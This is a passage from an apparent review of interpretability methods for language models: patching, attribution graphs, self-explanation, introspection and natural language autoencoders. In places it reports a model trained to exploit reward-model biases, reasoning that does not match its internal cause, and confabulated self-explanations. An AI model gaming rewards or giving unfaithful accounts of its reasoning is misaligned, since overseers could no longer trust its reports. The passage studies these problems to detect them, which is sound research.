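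They suggest that retrieval works like an associative memory, in which words in the prompt are clues to an answer. To study how this could work, they designed a toy task for a network with a single layer. Each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and the context consists mainly of tokens that share many concepts with the right answer. In their mathematical solution, attention averages the context tokens, and a weight matrix called the value matrix connects the average with possible answers. Each answer t then gets the score

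score(t) = (context tokens that differ from t in exactly one concept) / (all context tokens)

Suppose a context has four tokens, three that are clues to "Paris" and one that is a clue to "Guam". The scores are 0.75 and 0.25. If we add four more clues to "Guam", the scores become 0.375 and 0.625, and the network answers "Guam". In this scheme, "not" is just one more token to count, so it can't cancel the word next to it.

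The researchers also trained networks on the task and replaced their value matrices with the one from the mathematical solution. Accuracy didn't fall significantly, which is good evidence that the trained networks work roughly this way. But the toy task has no grammar or word order. The researchers changed only the prompts in their experiments with GPT-2, Gemma and Llama 2, so counting clues is only a possible explanation of context hijacking in those models. A natural next step would be to patch the activations at "Guam" and see whether "Paris" returns.

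### Unnatural activations

A common objection to all these interventions is that they put a model into states that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that the same thing can happen with almost any shape, and they found that three popular methods produced unnatural activations.

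Changing a model's internal activity can produce unnatural activations, which is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But these activations might switch on a hidden pathway that ordinary prompts never use. If that pathway happens to produce the expected answer, we would wrongly conclude that we had found the normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training interventions to keep activations closer to natural ones, though they describe this as a first step.

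We could instead try to detect the bad cases. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags patched activations that are unusually far from typical ones, and treats them as harmful if they also have a large effect. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance helps identify the bad cases. They added hidden pathways to four models and made sure that no test prompt activated these pathways, so they knew which interventions depended on them. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". By two common distance measures, successful interventions that relied on a hidden pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. The distance measure that reward-lens uses gave inconsistent results.

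Liu and Chen also developed a test of what happens after the intervention. It limits later neurons to the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. When they applied standard interventions to the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes in any test relied heavily on activity outside these ranges. None did when the patch copied the whole activation at a token.

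That is reassuring, but the test can miss planted pathways. It caught 80 to 94% of the successes that relied on them when neurons were outside their usual ranges, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

The danger is greater when researchers use an algorithm to search for a direction that produces the desired answer. In the models with planted pathways of the more detectable kind, 81 to 100% of the successes found this way on the he-or-she task came mostly through those pathways. A patch that copies whole activations from a real prompt involves no search, so no algorithm can select a direction that works through them.

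A control patch can also help show whether a patch changed the response merely by disrupting the model with unnatural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes patches at two neighbouring positions in Gemma 3, which changed the activations by nearly the same small amount. One restored 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence, and the other restored −1.4%. If the patches had merely disrupted the model, both should have had similar effects.

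### Backup components

A model may also compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this also happens on ordinary text when individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, are ablated. The repair was partial and varied in size.

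If we ablate a component and the model still answers "school bus driver", the component may still have produced the original answer, since other components may have taken over only after the ablation. If the answer stays the same but becomes less likely, the drop in probability may understate how much the component contributed.

If either of two components is enough to produce the response, ablating one leaves the response intact, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings it back. We can therefore run the test in both directions. We can also ablate the suspected backup at the same time, or hold later components at their activations from the original run so that they can't compensate.

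### The cost of testing every combination

Testing components one at a time isn't enough because of backups and joint effects. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that a complete account of n components would require intervening on every possible subset. As with exact Shapley values, this takes 2ⁿ runs, and even a small model has many thousands of neurons.

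A gradient shortcut estimates the effect of every single patch at once, using one backward pass. For a component whose activation is h in one run and h′ in another, the estimate is

(h − h′) × (rate at which the output changes with h)

The estimate is exact only if the output changes in a straight line between h′ and h, which it often doesn't.

Learned masks are slower but use actual interventions. In Matryoshka attribution, every component has a score s, and training repeats the following steps many times. The algorithm picks a random number k and gives each component a mask value α = sigmoid(s + c), choosing c so that the mask values add up to k. It then replaces each component's activation with a blend:

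α × (the activation computed in this run) + (1 − α) × (the activation from another prompt)

Finally, it adjusts the scores so that the model better preserves its original answer. Because k changes from step to step, the scores end up ranking the components by how useful they are to keep, whether we keep a few or many.

On a public benchmark, this method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the activations of all the others, and measures how strongly the model still prefers its original answer. But the score has no upper limit, so a method can score highly by making the preference stronger than it was in the full model. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that counts only whether the original answer stays ahead, and gives more weight to small sets of components. On this measure, learned masks had little or no advantage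 over gradient shortcuts, and integrated gradients did slightly better than the standard version of their method for some types of component.

Patching one component at a time produced rankings similar to those from the learned masks. The weaker gradient methods differed mostly in how they ranked the MLPs. Meng and colleagues located recall in the MLPs, so a poor gradient method might wrongly rank the components most likely to store a learned association.

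A ranking also doesn't tell us which combinations of components work. If two components are interchangeable, a mask may keep one and discard the other, and the result wouldn't show that the discarded one would have worked as well. The method also learns its scores from a set of paired prompts, so to apply it to the school bus driver, we would have to write many prompts that might trigger the same link, such as other sentences about people who like yellow. The scores would reflect what those prompts have in common, so we would still have to patch the highest-ranked components in the original prompt to see whether they mattered there.

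## Can the path from prompt to response be traced step by step?

Patching can show which activations carry an effect, but not what they represent or how one leads to the next. Circuit tracing is meant to show both. It produces a diagram, called an attribution graph, that traces steps from the words of the prompt, through recognisable concepts, to one token of the response.

Anthropic published the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

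### Replacing the MLPs with features

The method begins with a substitute for the model's MLPs, whose neurons the researchers consider too hard to interpret one by one. The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from a list of features, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. Each feature reads the activations x that enter its layer:

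a = JumpReLU(w · x)

Here w contains the feature's weights, and JumpReLU keeps its input if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The feature then contributes to the predicted MLP output in its own layer and every later layer. As with a sparse autoencoder, training keeps most features at zero.

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. It is far from a perfect copy, with a normalised error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder in place of its MLPs. The most likely next token under this replacement model matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict.

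The replacement model's predictions aren't accurate enough to explain one particular reply, so the researchers make two corrections for each prompt. They add error terms, which are the differences between the MLPs' real outputs and the predicted ones. They also freeze the attention pattern by recording how much each token takes from each earlier token in the original model and treating those amounts as constants. The corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

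### Drawing and pruning the graph

With attention frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge = activation of the source × effective weight from source to target

Suppose a feature for Texas has three inputs. A Dallas feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.0, a "state" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, and an error term contributes −0.4. The total is 2.2, so the Texas feature is active if its threshold is 1. Without the Dallas feature, the total would be 0.2 and the Texas feature would be inactive.

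The graph connects prompt tokens, active features and error terms to the possible output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

If Dallas supplies 0.7 of the input to Texas, Texas supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", and Dallas also supplies 0.1 of that input directly, then Dallas's total influence on "Austin" is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.38. Pruning removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

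Hundreds of nodes may still remain. The researchers label each feature using the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes, then combine features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. One feature in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part matters for the prompt, so the feature goes in the Texas group. This is a judgement call, and someone who expects to find Texas could read too much into a vague feature. Lindsey and colleagues reduce this risk by fixing their labels and groups before they measure the results of any intervention.

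### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which it gives a 98% probability. It might have a direct link from Dallas to Austin, perhaps learned from similar sentences, or it might first find the state and then its capital.

In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from "state". Meanwhile, "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The capital and Texas features together make "Austin" more likely, partly through a "say Austin" group of features that promotes that word. The graph also contains an edge straight from Dallas to the "say Austin" group, so the model has both a two-step route and a shortcut. If it had only the shortcut, the Texas features might still be active, but they would have little influence on the answer.

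Interventions can test this account, although some are more informative than others:

| Intervention | Expected if the answer depends on Texas | Expected if Dallas leads directly to Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas | Austin becomes less likely | Austin becomes less likely |
| Replace Texas with California | Sacramento | Austin |

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the leading answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). This confirms that the Dallas features affect the answer, but it fits both accounts.

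For the more informative test, they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they set the Texas features to −2 times their original activations and added the California features at double strength. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta" (78%). Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire gave "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", but the researchers had to add them at eight times their strength, perhaps because these features fit less naturally into a prompt about a state.

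This is strong evidence that the model can use whichever place is active in the middle to choose a capital. It doesn't show as clearly how much the shortcut normally contributes. Setting the Texas features to a negative value removes them and also pushes the model away from Austin, which could overpower a direct link from Dallas. We could test the shortcut better by setting the Texas features to zero, adding nothing, and measuring how much of Austin's probability remains.

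A graph for the school bus driver might likewise show "yellow" activating features for school buses, which then promote "school". Or it might show a direct edge from "yellow" to "school". Both would be learned associations. If the path goes through the school bus features, replacing them with features for fire engines should make the model call the man a firefighter.

Graphs can also separate a specific association from the general effect of a prompt's wording. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in the 18-layer model, which gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. One route ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another ran from the name to features about basketball, which promoted "basketball" and inhibited "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either route made "basketball" much less likely but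 had a smaller effect on the other route.

### Why did the model put chocolate in soup?

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a strange response from a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during reinforcement learning. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and the training had explicitly taught the model to act on it. When asked for the best one-word ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

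Lindsey and colleagues had already found features that represented reward-model biases, but the graph showed only a weak path from these features to "chocolate". Stronger paths came from features for things like herbs, which have nothing to do with chocolate. The researchers infer that training had built a direct link from recipes in general to chocolate.

But when they suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". A weak path can change which of two answers the model gives, and strong suppression may also do more than cancel the path's normal contribution. We therefore can't dismiss a suspected cause just because its edges are weak.

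### How often does the method work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist and warn that the examples are a biased sample. So if we traced the school bus prompt and found no route from "yellow" to buses, that would be only weak evidence against the guess.

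Even a readable graph may misrepresent the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and measured the effect on other features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence between the same pairs of features in their graphs. They also made the same changes in both the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single short edge is more trustworthy than a long chain.

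Some of the agreement between the graph's predictions and Lindsey and colleagues' intervention tests is also automatic. When they intervene, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, apart from the change they are making. The direct effects predicted by the graph must then appear before that layer, whatever the model would normally do. They also tend to choose the layer where the intervention has the largest effect. The change in the model's final answer is better evidence, and they give it the most weight.

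### What the graph leaves out

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't find what had activated the features behind the refusal. The transcoder probably works worst on unusual text, which is a serious weakness for explaining strange responses to strange prompts.

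Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out why the model attends to particular words. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the word came from the earlier "Sally", which helps us check whether the model copied its answer, but not why the model attended to that word. More of the explanation is missing for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that explains attention patterns using features and adds this information to the graphs.

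A response may also depend on a feature that is inactive. Haiku has features, active by default, that make it respond that it can't answer a question. The name of a famous person such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. If a name that merely sounds familiar also suppresses them, the model may invent an answer. A standard graph includes only active features, so it would leave out the suppressed ones. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

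Finally, each graph explains one output token, and the cause may lie much earlier in the text. Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back across the whole line to the line break before it, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there produced a line ending in "habit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that tracing takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words, and says the method needs improvement before it can handle reasoning thousands of words long.

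### Getting programs to label the graphs

Outside researchers can now make graphs too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for popular models with public weights. Training a new transcoder still takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Once a transcoder exists, most of the remaining work is reading the graphs, which three projects have tried to automate.

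*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) labels features by testing them on new prompts. In the Dallas prompt, one feature of Gemma 2 peaks at "is". A language model writes four or five related prompts, and in these the feature also peaks at "the" and "as", always near "capital", so fixed rules label it as promoting "capital" rather than representing "is". For the Dallas graph, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

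The labels were checked by swapping one state's features for another's. Across 2,450 swaps, 72.8% produced the intended capital. Random features, matched in number and layer, succeeded in 0.7% of swaps, and features chosen for high influence in the graph succeeded in 4.2%. In 49 swaps that aimed for Austin, the automatic labels worked 40 times and human labels 38 times. On other subjects, the success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names.

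These checks show that the labels pick out features with the right kind of effect, but they are weaker evidence that the model gets from the city to the capital through the state. For each pair, the researchers tried swapping the features for the city, the state and the capital in every combination, at several strengths, and counted the best result. A swap that includes features for the target capital can succeed by promoting the capital's name directly, even if the state plays no part.

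*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses neurons instead of transcoder features. For each neuron, it records which prompt tokens activate the neuron and which output tokens the neuron promotes, then groups neurons with similar records. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the record from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real records. On eight groups chosen by humans, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and the automatic descriptions of what a group promotes scored higher than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65).

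They also set groups of neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, which originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. "Austin" may have remained the top answer because the model used a shortcut, but other neurons may also represent Texas or may have compensated for the loss. The label combines the city and the state, so this test can't separate the two steps.

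A simpler approach is to give a language model the descriptions of the features and ask it to group them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this with GPT-5 mini for 100 questions about capitals. The middle step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. Their system found a group for that step in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, it missed features for the step, and in the third, no such features remained after pruning. The method costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

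To check the labels, the researchers gave a language model the description of a group and asked it to pick the one feature in ten that belonged to it. On 15 graphs that humans had annotated, the model picked correctly 80.8% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 66.6% of the time for the human groups. In another test, the model had to find the five texts in ten that activated the group, and its scores for automatic and human groups were almost the same.

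A description can pass both tests even if the group has no effect on the answer. The labelling model is also given the original prompt and the most likely answers, so it could label a group "Texas" from those alone. Patel and colleagues therefore intervened on the middle-step groups they had found. Setting a group to zero made the correct capital less likely, and doubling it made it more likely. This is good evidence that most of the groups are real and affect the answer.

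But we should expect a success rate below 97% for strange responses, because capital questions are among the best-understood cases and we know in advance what the middle step should be. When Patel and colleagues tried arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. They also ran their system on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another model select the ten most interesting graphs, read those ten, and judged two of them interesting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma 2 continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text never mentions water, and further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River". This is closer to what we would look for in the school bus prompt, but the paper doesn't report an intervention on the river features, so their role is still a guess.

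### From one prompt to a general link

If a graph showed "yellow" leading to school buses, and swapping in fire engines changed the man's job, we would have a well-supported account of this prompt. But the guess is about a link stored in the weights, which should also have an effect on other prompts that mention yellow.

The edges can't establish this alone, because each depends on the attention pattern and activations for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated weights between features that stay the same for every prompt, but many of these connect features that are never active together. Such a weight can be large and yet never affect anything the model writes. To filter these out, they multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features occur together:

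adjusted weight = weight × average(aₛ · aₜ) / average(aₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target, averaged over many texts. The adjusted weights were easier to interpret, but they depend heavily on which features occur together. They also handle inhibition badly, because two features are never active together if one always suppresses the other.

The more direct approach is to trace other prompts, such as "Her favourite colour is yellow. She works as a", and repeat the swap in each. We should decide beforehand which results would count against the link. The same link may still look different from one graph to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them, because the transcoder had divided what seems to be one concept among many narrower features. If a particular school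 bus feature is missing from another graph, we would have to check whether a similar one has replaced it before concluding that the link is absent.

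## Can a model put the reason for a response into words?

The simplest way to investigate a strange reply is to ask the model why it gave that reply. If we ask about the man who likes yellow, the model will probably answer that school buses are yellow. That may be the real cause, but the answer is weak evidence for it. The explanation is a response to a new prompt that contains both "yellow" and "school bus driver", so anyone who read that prompt could give the same explanation without knowing anything about the model's activations.

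In principle, the model could explain its reply better than an outside reader could, because attention gives it access to the activations at earlier tokens, including those that led to the reply. But ordinary training does little to encourage using those activations in explanations, because people and scoring systems can judge whether an explanation sounds right but usually can't check it against the activations.

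A faithful explanation should at least predict how the response changes when we change the prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find unexpected responses, mostly in real conversations, and to test possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 runs, Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. The code had an input called "max" that didn't set the maximum. When the agent renamed the inputs "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. In another case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" led a model to turn a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the agent changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

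Without special training, models can be very bad at predicting whether their answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint. They chose the questions so that the answer would change about half the time. The model predicted a change only 0.4% of the time.

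### Does written reasoning match the internal computation?

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more promising than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the answer can depend on the reasoning. But the answer may already be determined before the model writes an argument for it, or the reasoning may leave out the cue that influenced the answer.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect unfaithful reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B using attribution graphs (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*). In each sentence of the reasoning, their method picks a few tokens where the model was uncertain and a different token would change what follows. It traces a graph for these tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into a list of numbers. The method then averages the model's activations over the sentence to get a second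 list, which represents the sentence as written. If the two lists fit together badly across the reasoning as a whole, the method classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

The method was right 69 to 78% of the time on four sets of questions, about logic, facts, maths and biology. A language model that judged only the text was right 53 to 74% of the time. But the labels used to score them came from people who looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as an argument built backwards from its conclusion, and who couldn't know what had caused each answer. They would probably have labelled an argument faithful if it read well but omitted the decisive cue. The method also doesn't identify the real cause when it finds a mismatch, and a detector trained on one subject often did badly on another when maths was involved.

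### Can a model detect its own internal activity?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether models can report their internal states. An accurate report counts as introspection only if it depends on the internal state and the model didn't work it out by reading its own earlier output. The model must also recognise the state before putting it into words. If researchers push a model towards the word "love", it might answer "I am thinking about love" without having recognised anything.

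Lindsey used steering to create internal states with known content. To get a direction for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey took the model's activations for that word and subtracted its average activations for other words, then added this direction to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Adding the same directions didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the result.

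Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in open models, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Part of the effect, but apparently not all, may come from the model detecting that the text is unusual given the steering. A little extra training raised the detection rate to as much as 95.5%, and the trained models correctly named 71.2% of concepts absent from that training. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the output probabilities of open models show signs of detection even when the sampled answer is "no". A model's "no" therefore doesn't prove that it lacks the information.

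Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it gave a reply. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the concept only after the forced word didn't have this effect.

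So the model's answer about its intention depended partly on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave was false. A model might likewise correctly report that it meant to say "school bus driver" but give the wrong reason.

### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues tried to improve self-explanation by training for it directly. They taught models to give three kinds of explanation, taking the correct answers from existing methods:

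- What a feature represents: the explainer receives the feature's direction in place of a token and writes a description such as "city names". It learns from labels that an automated procedure had based on the texts that activate each feature.
- What activation patching would do: the researchers patched activations and trained the explainer to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.
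- What removing part of the prompt would do: they removed the hint from a multiple-choice question and trained the explainer to predict the result in the same way.

They then compared explainers made from a copy of the model under study with explainers made from a different model. For describing activations, the score below is the correlation between the activity a description predicts and the real activity. For the other tasks, it is the share of predictions that were exactly right.

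| Task | Model under study | Explainer made from the same model | Explainer made from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing activations | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Predicting the effect of a patch | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Predicting the effect of a patch | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 33.1% |

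A copy of a model usually explained that model better than a different model did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored at most 0.34 at describing the small Llama's activations. The exception is the last row, where Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama's own copy did. That copy got 21.0% right before training, and training didn't improve it.

The advantage may come mainly from a copy already using the right format for the activations, rather than from self-knowledge. The large Llama's score rose from 0.13 to 0.34 when researchers first taught it to convert the small model's activations into its own format. Without the activations, Qwen's explainer still got 59.9% right in the patching task, compared with 64.0% with them. Most of its success therefore came from the rest of its input, such as the prompt.

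Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own responses. This improved predictions for new prompts from other sources, including prompts with hints. But if we already suspect the word "yellow", we can replace it and run the model again instead of asking for a prediction. A model that could suggest a cause nobody had thought of would be more useful, but training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

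### Translating activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates a model's activations at a single token into a written description, without asking the model anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, the method uses three copies of the model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations h at one token in one layer. The activation verbalizer receives h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z, without seeing the prompt. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and produces R(z), its estimate of the original activations. Training minimises the reconstruction error

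L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and descriptions. The training algorithm can reduce the reconstructor's error directly. It trains the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions with smaller errors score higher. An additional penalty helps to keep the text readable.

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

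where h̄ is the average of the activations over many texts. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the share is 0.7.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives activations in this way, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and described what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. This initial training brought the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction error then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

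Most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning, rather than in a private code that the two copies developed. Reconstruction got only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

That meaning can still be wrong, because the loss does not reward a description for being true. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. A passport number likewise identifies a person without describing them. In earlier work by Slava Chalnev, discussed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the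 round trip worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* supports the argument with experiments. The experimenters trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with a normal warm start and one with a warm start in which Claude had to write false statements about each text. After full training, the normal NLA explained 0.70 of the variance. The other explained 0.68, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. Both usually got the last token right, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction. When the experimenters kept only what Claude's descriptions said about the end of the text, an NLA still explained 0.67.

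Training does remove some nonsense. In another run, every warm-start description ended by calling for the destruction of Carthage. This sentence disappeared within 100 training steps because it was the same every time and so couldn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement that varies with the text can help, so training may keep it. These experiments show that variance explained is a poor measure of whether a description is true, though they used one small model and a fairly small training set.

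### Which claims in a description can we believe?

Researchers call the false details in these descriptions confabulations. In one example, the NLA correctly described a text as being about Korean historical records but named a source that the text never mentions. This pattern is typical. For the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about people and other named things and 24% about specific details.

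Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. If "school bus" appears in one description and "a yellow taxi in Chicago" in the next, we might believe that the model represents yellow vehicles but not that it represents Chicago. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

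The researchers found these patterns in claims they could check against the text. We can't check claims about what the model was thinking that way, and the patterns may not hold for them. Repeated claims can also share a mistake, because the same verbalizer writes every description and activations at neighbouring tokens contain much of the same information.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding 50 steps at the end of training. In these steps, a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found more training on reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. After the first 100 steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and at mentioning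 a plausible way to solve a maths problem.

### Editing the description to change the response

If a description captures something that the model uses, then editing the description and translating it back into activations should change the response in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet about the carrot, in which Claude plans to end the second line with "rabbit". They took the description of Opus 4.6's activations at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction for steering:

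h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number, but without the formula it always gave an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activations at the end of the formula, then steered the model at that token with the resulting direction. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction. This suggests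 that the edit affected how the model represented the reward, which then affected its choice of number. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

A successful edit shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a direction with the right kind of effect. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right about this particular prompt, because the same direction might also work where the description doesn't apply. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Gemma 3 got a maths problem wrong, and the mistake seemed to appear in the description of its activations. Editing the mistake out of the description and steering with the difference made the model answer correctly, but a direction made in a similar way from a different problem also did so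 17% of the time.

The strength of the edit matters too. *VERS* (2026) edited descriptions to change how often a reasoning model expresses doubt, for example by starting a paragraph with "Wait". At high strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so a change in behaviour no longer showed that the edit's meaning had caused it. *VERS* therefore tested single edits at a low strength and compared them with random directions of the same length.

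### Do the descriptions add anything to the prompt?

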